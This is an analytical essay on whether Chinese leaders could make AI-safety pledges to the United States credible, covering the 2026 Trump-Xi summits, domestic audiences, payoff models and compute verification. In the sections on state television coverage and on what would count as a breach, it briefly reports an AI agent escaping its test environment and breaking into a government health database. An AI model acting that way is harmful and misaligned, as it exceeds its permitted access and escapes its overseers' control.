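Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, researchers at Fudan University cited American press reports that the two sides had narrowed the AI agenda to three risks, one of which was AI failing unexpectedly or escaping control. The official Chinese account of the talks on 14 May, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), does not mention AI. Neither does the foreign minister's long summary of the results, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*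 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). A ministry spokesman said only on 19 May, in reply to a question, that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had discussed shared safety standards in May but signed nothing.

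Xi was much more explicit in Washington. In public remarks at the White House on 24 September, he said that the two countries had the ability and the duty to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted this with a post that morning by Trump, who said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Trump added that this was China's position too. According to the Chinese account of the private talks, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said that "AI must be kept under human control" and Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

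*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Xi's line closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier, and that it let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. That may explain the timing, but Xi did not need to borrow the wording, since his government had used nearly the same words in 2023.

Two days later the governments published matching texts on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set the two versions side by side. They differ mainly in their name for the technology. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", and according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. In Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026),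 the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and its own text kept the old term. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows how easily one government can describe as agreed a point that the other has only declined to dispute.

That matters for the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Xinhua's Chinese-language report by Yang and Wang (2026), includes one sentence on AI from Xi's remarks. It says that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but does not mention military AI.

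The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would let a drone choose a target by itself as long as a person had ordered the operation, which the first version would rule out. Neither version is in the Xinhua report by Yang and Wang. According to a headline on Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

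Xi may well have said something like this in the meeting, since Bessent had no need to invent it and it goes only slightly beyond the nuclear statement. But an audience cost requires a public commitment, and a Chinese citizen who relied on Xinhua would not know that Xi had made one.

### What Chinese audiences heard

Xinhua and the other state outlets told people at home that their government favours human control of AI, but seldom described this as a limit on China. In July, Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026) reported a foreign ministry promise to carry out the Chinese and US leaders' "important consensus" on AI. The ministry did not say in that promise what the consensus was.

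State television covered the subject at much greater length on 5 October, in CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("World Weekly: a turning point for Chinese and American AI?"). The programme listed the two countries' understandings since 2023, including the nuclear statement from Lima, so Beijing has not hidden that promise from the Chinese public. But its examples of AI going wrong were all American, including a US military system that mistook a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material and an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health database. CCTV also cited analysts who thought Washington preferred loose rules to keep its technological lead, and contrasted this with China's support for open models and shared benefits.

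A viewer could finish the programme convinced that AI needs human control without ever considering that China might violate this principle. If an American official later accused Beijing of violating it, the accusation would come from the country the programme had presented as the problem.

### What would count as a breach?

A country that calls for joint action with another cannot easily breach that call on its own. If Beijing did nothing about AI safety next year, it could say that Washington had failed to cooperate, and many Chinese people would find that plausible given Trump's stated views. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported his warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

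| Statement | Whose conduct it covers | What would break it | Who in China could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Every government and developer | Covert AI propaganda abroad, perhaps; most of it is too general to break | The agencies and contractors involved |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | China's and America's own forces | A system able to launch without a human decision | A few senior officers and engineers |
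| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | Hiding a serious incident from the other side | The laboratory, its regulators, and the public if the harm spread |
| AI "under human control", September and November 2026 | Both countries | Unclear | Developers, if anyone |
| Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Both armed forces | Depends on which of his versions applies | Officers and engineers |

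Even the nuclear statement has a large grey area. China's move towards launching on warning could leave a commander only minutes to decide. Suppose an AI system that had never been wrong in an exercise reported incoming missiles and recommended a response. The commander might do little more than agree, and no one outside the command system could tell. Beijing could still say it had kept its word, because a human would have given the order.

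The general promise of human control, by contrast, is too broad for anyone to say when China has broken it. If an agent built by a Chinese company escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's did this year, officials could call it an accident, punish the company, and say that their response proved humans were in control. An observer could check compliance with a rule against training any system above a stated size, or one against letting AI improve itself without approval. Beijing has accepted neither rule, and according to Stan it dismissed as fearmongering a proposal from within the AI industry to slow development.

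The incident channel is more promising because, if the governments ever list the incidents they must report, concealing one would be a clear breach. The September texts contain no such list. On 11 November, Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that Bessent hoped the two countries would agree on ways to notify each other of risks and would compare how they test large models.

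### Citizens

Chinese people are unusually positive about AI. In the *Ipsos AI Monitor* for 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The 2025 *Edelman Trust Barometer* found that 72% of people in China and 32% of Americans trusted AI. Both surveys ran online, and Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population.

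People can want the government to supervise AI products closely and still want Chinese companies to keep building better ones. In April 2023 the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing research group, asked 566 people in China about an open letter from American campaigners that called for a pause in training the largest models. More than 90% wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models that serve the public, but only about a third supported a pause of six months or longer. The sample was small and the survey is more than three years old, but the gap between the two answers is large.

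None of these surveys asked how people would feel if China broke a promise about AI to another country. The peacekeeping experiment by Li and Chen suggests that some would dislike the inconsistency, but pride in the new system might outweigh that, particularly if they thought the United States was pulling ahead. Surveys seldom ask Chinese citizens to weigh AI safety against national competition, so it is hard to say which feeling would be stronger.

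Most citizens would never face that choice, because they would not hear about a classified training run or the software in a missile base. They would notice an AI failure that cut off their electricity or emptied their bank accounts, but they would be angry about the loss rather than the broken pledge. In any case, few Chinese people say they would protest over foreign policy.

### Scientists

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have asked for stricter limits than their government has accepted. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, met foreign researchers in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines. These included that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 both men signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence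 until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

These scientists would probably object to a breach more sincerely than anyone else, and some have access to the leadership. Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 praising his work. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who also signed the 2024 statement, chairs an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance.

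People who would object to a breach might not find out about one. A professor might hear from a former student that a company had trained a model it should not have, or notice that a research group had stopped publishing. But he would have no right to inspect a military laboratory, and revealing what he had learned could count as leaking state secrets.

Two episodes from other fields show that Chinese experts can expose a breach and help to get someone punished for it. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had many more SARS cases than the government admitted. Within weeks the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. In 2018, when the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had produced gene-edited babies, more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned him publicly, and a court later sent him to prison for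 three years. But the people punished were subordinates or an individual researcher, and neither case involved scientists turning on the top leader over something he had ordered.

### Companies

Chinese AI companies want to build more capable systems and sell them. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal. In December 2024 Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and 13 others signed voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety teams, but they did not agree to limit what the models could do.

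Chinese AI companies would be the first to know of many breaches, since their own engineers would be responsible. A company that secretly exceeded an agreed limit would gain from keeping quiet, but its competitors would not. If Alibaba were holding back a model to comply with a pledge and suspected that a rival was cheating, it would have a commercial reason to complain. Such rivalry is probably the most useful source of objections in China's private sector, because it doesn't depend on anyone caring about promises to foreigners. But complaints would work only if the government wanted the rule enforced. A company that reported a breach to the officials who had authorised it would achieve nothing and might get into trouble.

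The dispute over Nvidia's H200 chips shows how little Chinese companies can do when Beijing disagrees with them. Stan reported that Washington had allowed about ten of them, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September. In November, Bessent instead attributed the small number of Chinese orders to China's efforts to develop its own chips. The companies presumably applied because they wanted the hardware, and nothing suggests that they punished Beijing for withholding it. They also remember that when Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in October 2020, the authorities stopped the stock market listing of his company Ant Group within days.

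Access to foreign chips could still give Chinese companies a reason to want Beijing to keep a pledge, as exporters had with the agreement on commercial hacking. If Washington relaxed its export controls in return for verified restraint, the companies could lose their supply after a breach. They would have this reason only if Washington was likely to discover a breach.

### Ministries

Ministries want different things from AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, wants models that do not produce politically unacceptable answers. The economic ministries want AI used throughout the economy. A State Council plan published in August 2025 sets a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and devices by 2027. The commerce ministry is involved in the talks with Washington, and its spokesman announced the first AI dialogue in September, after Vice-Premier He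 Lifeng met Bessent in New York. For these officials, AI is partly a bargaining issue, linked to tariffs and chips.

The foreign ministry has the most to lose from a broken promise as such, because its diplomats have to make China's next promise. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, as Roytburg reported, and it has based much of its AI diplomacy on the claim that it is more responsible than the Americans. An exposed breach would embarrass the diplomats who made that claim. But the organization's members joined mainly for access to technology, so they might not mind a breach much, and the ministry carries out policy that more powerful people decide.

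The Cyberspace Administration sees more of Chinese AI than any other regulator, but there is a lot it can miss. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to submit to a security assessment and register their models with it. The rules exempt models that an organisation develops and uses without offering them to the public in China. A company could therefore train a very powerful model for its own research, or for the army, without the regulator learning of it through this process. Regulators can fine a company or shut down its service, but they have no comparable power over the leaders who appoint them.

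### The armed forces and the Politburo

The People's Liberation Army wants more AI. In 2022 the party congress called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. When diplomats discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2018, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous ones but not on developing them. It later defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started.

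Officers might well object to a machine that could launch nuclear weapons, since it would take over their job and could kill them all by mistake. They would also be among the very few who knew it existed. But an officer who learned that China had deployed conventionally armed autonomous drones, in violation of Bessent's version of the agreement, would probably regard them as good equipment. He would have even less reason to protest if he thought the Americans were doing the same. Xi has also just purged the high command, where any general who objected would be serving.

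The Politburo could know more than any other audience, because it could order reports from every ministry, company and military unit. At its study session on AI in April 2025, Xi told members that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for a nationwide effort to make China self-reliant in the technology, and for systems to monitor its dangers and respond to emergencies. The members thus have reasons to want both speed and caution, and no public record shows how they would choose between them in a particular case.

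Xi's colleagues would find caution most appealing if AI threatened the party's own power. The party could not control a system that its makers could not control, so even a Politburo member who cared nothing for China's promises to Washington could oppose building one. Xi's colleagues might then resist a dangerous project, though only within the narrow limits of what they dare say to him. But they would resist just as hard if he had never mentioned human control to Biden or Trump, and they would have no such reason to resist a secret system that they believed the party could control.

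## Could a Chinese leader make breaking an AI pledge costly at home?

The people in China best able to discover a broken AI pledge would mostly gain from the breach, and those most likely to object have little power over Xi. He could try to change that by exposing himself to punishment if he breaks the pledge, as autocrats sometimes do. Chinese leaders took such a risk in 1999 when they let crowds march on the American embassy, but Xi has less dangerous ways to do it for AI.

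Under the conditions Weeks set out, any such device has to help people act together against the leader, give them a reason to disapprove of a breach, and let foreign governments see that he could be punished for it. Someone in China also has to find out about the breach, and people are less likely to learn of a secret training run than of a retreat in a military crisis.

### A precise pledge in Xi's name

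When Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he was more specific about helping other countries than about safety. In the speech, which Xinhua published as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars within five years, and promised that 30 countries would be able to use a Chinese AI weather-warning system. Those governments can count what they receive. On safety, he said that laws, monitoring and emergency systems should ensure that AI "is always under human control", but gave no figure or date.

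A pledge of restraint could be just as specific. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI internationally. Four would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Xi could announce such a limit on the evening news and have party newspapers explain that it applies to China.

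A public pledge with a specific figure would constrain Xi by giving citizens something to hold against him. Chinese respondents in Weiss and Dafoe's experiments approved of vague bluster, so breaking a vague promise about human control would probably do Xi very little harm at home. Broadcasting the pledge would also help officials coordinate slightly, because each would know that his colleagues had heard the same words. Foreign diplomats could watch the broadcast too.

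But people watching the news can't tell how much computation a laboratory has used. Putting Xi's name on the pledge would make a breach more embarrassing for him, but also more dangerous to mention. An official who reported that Xi had broken his word would be accusing the leader of dishonesty, whereas reporting that a ministry has missed its target is part of an official's job.

### Party decisions and officials' careers

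Chinese officials already write AI safety into their plans. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an AI Safety in China newsletter article on this year's legislative session, reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, called for AI legislation and faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for quickly setting up a comprehensive system to control those risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Neither proposal limits what China may build. The party could add a limit in a Central Committee decision and then count compliance when it assesses provincial leaders and the heads of state laboratories, as it does with the carbon-neutrality pledge.

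An official who cited a Central Committee decision could raise a suspected breach without appearing to attack Xi. That would make it less risky to object first, before knowing whether others would join. Officials who had given up projects to stay within the limit would also resent a rival who ignored it. Foreign governments could read the decision, but not any secret exemptions.

However, it is harder to assess whether a laboratory has stayed within the limit than to assess a quantity of coal, since laboratories will report that they complied whether or not they did. As with the carbon targets, the assessments would constrain Xi's subordinates more than Xi himself. Constraining subordinates still has some value to a foreign government, which also has to worry that an army unit or a province will break a pledge that Xi intends to keep.

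Legislation has a similar weakness. A law against specified training runs would give regulators clear grounds to punish companies, and foreigners could read it. But the party controls the courts, and the legislature, which removed presidential term limits for Xi, is very unlikely to refuse to amend an AI law. The main advantage of a law is that, to break the pledge, Xi would have to change it openly or let officials ignore it, and either might alert foreign governments.

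### A body with a duty to report

No single body in China can now say with authority that someone has broken an AI pledge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight ministries, agencies and armed forces with a stake in the subject, and finds that Beijing still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks from the most advanced AI. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, recommends that the American government deal with the Cyberspace Administration on mandatory testing and with the planning commission on broader AI policy. In late November CGTN's *China forms new ethics body to guide emerging tech* (2026) announced a national ethics committee at Fudan University in Shanghai. The committee will bring experts together to promote responsible innovation, a much weaker role than inspecting military laboratories.

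Suppose instead that the Central Committee created a commission with access to the records of every large computing centre, including the army's, and a duty to report any breach to the whole Politburo. Politburo members would all see the same evidence and have a legitimate reason to discuss it. The duty to report would also make silence riskier. In the earlier stag-hunt example, an official had to be five sixths sure that his colleagues would act. If keeping quiet about a breach might end his career, so that the value of lying low fell from 2 to 0, he would need to be only two thirds sure.

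*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) describes two measures that could support such a commission. Organisations likely to do prohibited research could submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that none was under way or planned. National leaders could also declare publicly that secret work on advanced AI is a serious offence, even if a superior has ordered it. Scher cites as a precedent a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The directive eventually had large consequences, but most of them came from Congress and the press after some of the material leaked. A Chinese official who reported Xi under a similar order would be relying on Xi's own order to justify disobeying him.

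The new commission would constrain Xi only if he could not easily replace its members or leave their seats empty. He has reduced the Central Military Commission from seven members to two, which is a discouraging precedent. Foreigners would see who the new commission's members were, but probably not which records the army let those members read.

### Scientists who can speak openly

Chinese scientists can already talk about the dangers of AI in alarming terms. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI, an American research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, quotes a warning that AI could eventually replace humankind and cause its extinction. Official opinion seems calmer. According to issue 24 of the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the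 danger unlikely in the near term.

Chinese companies and scientists would find it hard to accuse the government of breaking an AI pledge. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party's plans to use AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain companies and individual scientists. Xi could loosen that constraint by giving named scientists access to laboratories and promising not to punish them for publishing what they find.

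Scientists would readily disapprove of a dangerous breach, and an open letter would show each signatory how many others agreed. Such a letter would constrain Xi if his promise to protect scientists who spoke out were believable. Foreign governments would probably doubt that promise until a scientist had embarrassed the leadership over a real case and kept his job. Xi could start small, for example by letting researchers publish evidence that a state company had broken its own safety rules, but this would not prove that he would tolerate an accusation against himself.

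Scientists could also report breaches to foreigners. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI researchers in less than a year. They suggest offering asylum and creating reporting channels that can withstand intense surveillance. Scher also suggests paying informants. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If Beijing accepted such a scheme, foreign governments could punish a breach even if no one in China did. That punishment would not be an audience cost, because it would come from abroad, but it might be larger.

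### Stopping nationalist criticism

If Xi announced a limit on Chinese AI, nationalists might accuse him of giving in to the United States. He could visibly stop them, much as the authorities kept students on campus in 2001. As in 2001, stopping them would mainly be a sunk cost. It would not help people act together against a breach, and the nationalists he silenced would be among those most likely to welcome one.

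Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They explain that sunk costs are a poor way to make this promise, because a government with aggressive plans has even more to gain from its rivals' trust than a restrained one. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would accept, and wait until it is strong enough to cheat.

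The example of the tempted and ambitious leaders has the same problem. Without any later penalty, each gains 5 from a pledge he intends to break. A tempted leader who intends to keep his pledge gains only 1, because keeping it gives him 5 and building the weapon would give him 4. A sunk cost of 2 would therefore deter the sincere leader but not the leaders who intend to cheat.

Xi might be able to silence critics of an AI pledge even more easily. Few people would join a street protest about a limit on computation, and censors could delete most complaints before a foreign government noticed them.

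| Device | Does it help people act together? | Does it add disapproval of a breach? | Could foreigners see it? | Type of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise pledge in Xi's name | Slightly | Yes, among people who learn of the breach | Yes | Ties hands |
| Party decision and assessments | It gives objectors some cover | Among officials who complied | The decision, but not secret exemptions | Ties subordinates' hands |
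| Commission with a duty to report | Yes, if Xi cannot replace its members | Depends on who the members are | Its membership, but not its access | Ties hands |
| Protected scientists | Yes, among scientists | Little, since most would object anyway | Only after a real case | Ties hands |
| Stopping nationalist criticism | No | No | Only if the critics had a chance to speak | Sunk cost |

The devices would work better together. A precise rule and a commission that can investigate violations would each have little effect without the other. But combining them would require Xi to accept several new limits on his power at once.

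### When a breach might go unnoticed

In the earlier example, a leader who broke his pledge was certain to suffer the penalty of 6. If people at home have only a 0.3 chance of noticing the breach, the expected penalty falls to 1.8. The tempted leader then expects 5 + 4 − 1.8 = 7.2 from pledging and cheating, compared with 5 from keeping his word. The ambitious leader expects 15.2, compared with 12 from making no pledge. Both leaders therefore pledge and cheat, and foreign governments ignore the pledge once they work this out.

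With the full penalty of 6, the tempted leader keeps his word only if the expected penalty exceeds the 4 he would gain by breaking it, so the chance of detection must be above about 0.67. The ambitious leader would gain 5 from deceiving foreign governments, so stopping him from making a false pledge requires a chance of detection above about 0.83.

| Chance that people at home notice | Expected penalty | Tempted leader | Ambitious leader |
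|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | Pledges and cheats | Pledges and cheats |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | Pledges and keeps his word | Pledges and cheats |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | Pledges and keeps his word | Makes no pledge |
| 1, but nationalist approval offsets 3 | 3 | Pledges and cheats | Pledges and cheats |

In the last row, everyone learns of the breach, but nationalists' approval of the new weapon cancels half the penalty, so even certain detection does not restrain either leader. Whether this would happen with AI depends on what China had promised not to do. Nationalists might be proud of a secret military model, but few people would welcome a system that its own makers could not control.

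These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured their equivalents for China. They help show which part of the calculation each device could change. A precise pledge might raise the penalty above 6, while a commission or outspoken scientists might raise the chance of detection above 0.3. If the chance of detection stayed at 0.3, the penalty would have to be above 13.3 to bind the tempted leader and above 16.7 to screen out the ambitious one.

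The gain from cheating may also grow. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a government that expects AI to give it overwhelming power. They also describe a type shift problem, in which leaders' aims may change as dominance comes within reach. Both problems can also arise in democracies. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the breach helped the United States.

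### A leader can silence the audience he creates

If Xi is strong enough to set up a commission and protect its members, he is probably strong enough to abolish it. This objection would apply even if every device worked as intended when he announced it.

Hyde and Saunders (2020) argue in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* that a country's institutions set a default level of domestic constraint, which is generally higher in democracies. Leaders have some freedom, called agency space, to increase that constraint or insulate themselves from it. An autocrat can therefore increase his audience costs and a democratic leader can sometimes escape them, but they differ in how easily, how often and at what risk they can do so. An autocrat who stops working to constrain himself tends to return to a low default.

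The audience cost of breaking a pledge is limited by how easily the leader can remove the audience. Suppose the audience would impose a cost of 6 on Xi for a breach, but he could dissolve the commission and silence the scientists at a cost of 2. He would then never have to bear more than 2.

Hyde and Saunders also ask why autocrats do not constrain themselves more often, and a large part of the answer is that doing so is risky. People who can coordinate against Xi over AI can also do so over the economy or the succession. In the example, the tempted leader gains only 1 by making a believable pledge, so he would create an audience only if it added less than 1 to his other political risks. A ruler who has just purged his high command is unlikely to think that a new group of well-informed officials with the right to accuse him would add so little risk.

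But dismantling the audience could itself warn foreign governments. If half of the goodwill worth 5 was still to come when Xi abolished the commission, and foreign governments then withheld it, he would lose 2.5 on top of the loss of 2 from silencing people. That total of 4.5 would be enough to bind the tempted leader, but it would not stop the ambitious one from making a false pledge.

This would work only if foreigners recognised the warning. Xi removes officials so often, and for so many reasons, that one missing commissioner would mean little. He could also leave the commission in place but stop sending it the army's records. A regular public routine would be harder to abandon quietly. If named members signed a statement every six months that they had inspected certain sites and found no breach, a missing statement or signature would give other governments a reason to ask questions. The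 routine would not help much if Xi could safely force members to sign.

A weak audience might also be enough to restrain a leader who had little to gain from cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between racing towards superintelligence and pausing for safety. The payoffs depend on the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage, technological uncertainty, and the cost of a system that nobody can control. In this model, the costs of racing can exceed the benefits of winning, unlike in models where winning is always worth the effort.

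Suppose the weapon is worth 4 to the tempted leader, but he thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident, which he would count as a loss of 25. His expected gain from building it falls to 1.5. He would still cheat if there were no audience cost, but an expected penalty of 1.8 is enough to stop him. Foreign governments cannot see how he judges the danger, so they may still doubt his pledge even though the audience cost would make him keep it.

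### Costs that do not require a Chinese audience

Governments can make AI commitments costly without relying on punishment by citizens or officials. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. Two are familiar, tying hands and sunk costs. The other two differ in when the government pays and whether it can recover the money.

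| Signal | When the government pays | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the commitment | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk cost | At the start | Large testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification and accounting for how data centres use chips |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost through later actions | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

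China already bears some costs of this sort through its registration of public AI models. But Beijing wanted that system anyway, partly to control what the models say, so it is weak evidence of restraint towards foreigners. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner note that commitments are more credible when governments and companies send compatible messages. A pledge by Xi not to build superintelligence would be less convincing while Alibaba's chief executive was still calling it the company's ultimate goal.

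Installment costs have the same weakness as sunk costs, because a leader who plans to cheat can keep bearing them until he is ready to break his promise. Reducible costs are more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. In one version, it would house many of its AI chips in a foreign country, and American users would work with them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.

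China could in principle deposit chips too, and losing them would hurt because it is short of advanced chips. But the deposit would have to be worth more than the gain from cheating, and a government that had acquired overwhelming power might take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept this arrangement today. Beijing would probably like it even less, because it has been blocking imports of American chips to reduce its dependence on them.

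Foreign retaliation is a more familiar way to hold China to a pledge. The United States could restrict exports or raise tariffs after a breach, and the threat of sanctions probably did more than any domestic audience to restrain Chinese commercial hacking in 2015 and 2016. But retaliation has to come in time, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that states have to monitor their rivals' progress. If they find out only after a rival has built a decisive system, they may no longer be able to punish it.

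Foreign retaliation can add to domestic punishment. If foreign governments have a 0.6 chance of discovering a breach and would impose a penalty of 6, the expected foreign penalty is 3.6. Neither that nor the expected domestic penalty of 1.8 would be enough alone to bind even the tempted leader. Together they come to 5.4, which is enough to bind him and to stop the ambitious leader from making a false pledge. A domestic audience too weak to make a promise believable by itself could therefore still matter if foreigners were likely to discover a breach.

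Outside verification makes a breach of an AI pledge more likely to be caught, but it does not punish the breach. How well verification would work depends mainly on the size of what China had promised not to build. Koopmanschap and Barten measure computing power in H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Size of hidden facility, in H100-equivalents | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment and a constant demand of about 10 megawatts; satellites usually suffice if nobody hides the site |
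| 1,000 | Air-cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since the facility fits in a 12-metre container |

One satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. If a government actively concealed its work, outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. Public information about chip ownership is also incomplete. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest.

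Inspectors could get closer than satellites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments could start inspecting data centres now, but that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor them continuously. Intelligence agencies could look for other sites without Beijing's permission. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies.

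For this reason, Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let the United States and China keep their own verification efforts alongside those of an international body. Their draft would also forbid each country from interfering with the other's satellites and other remote monitoring, a rule taken from the Cold War treaty on anti-missile defences. Beijing may find that rule easier to accept than an independent commission at home, because the rule would not require it to give its own citizens any power.

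Foreign governments would therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a breach if China pledged not to build very large data centres, but much less chance if it pledged to stop certain research. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small, so foreign governments would depend heavily on people inside China to tell them about a breach of a research pledge.

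Some cooperation does not depend on detecting cheating. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic but vital. Each government has its own reasons to prevent accidents with the systems it builds, so it can take many precautions without trusting the other's promises.
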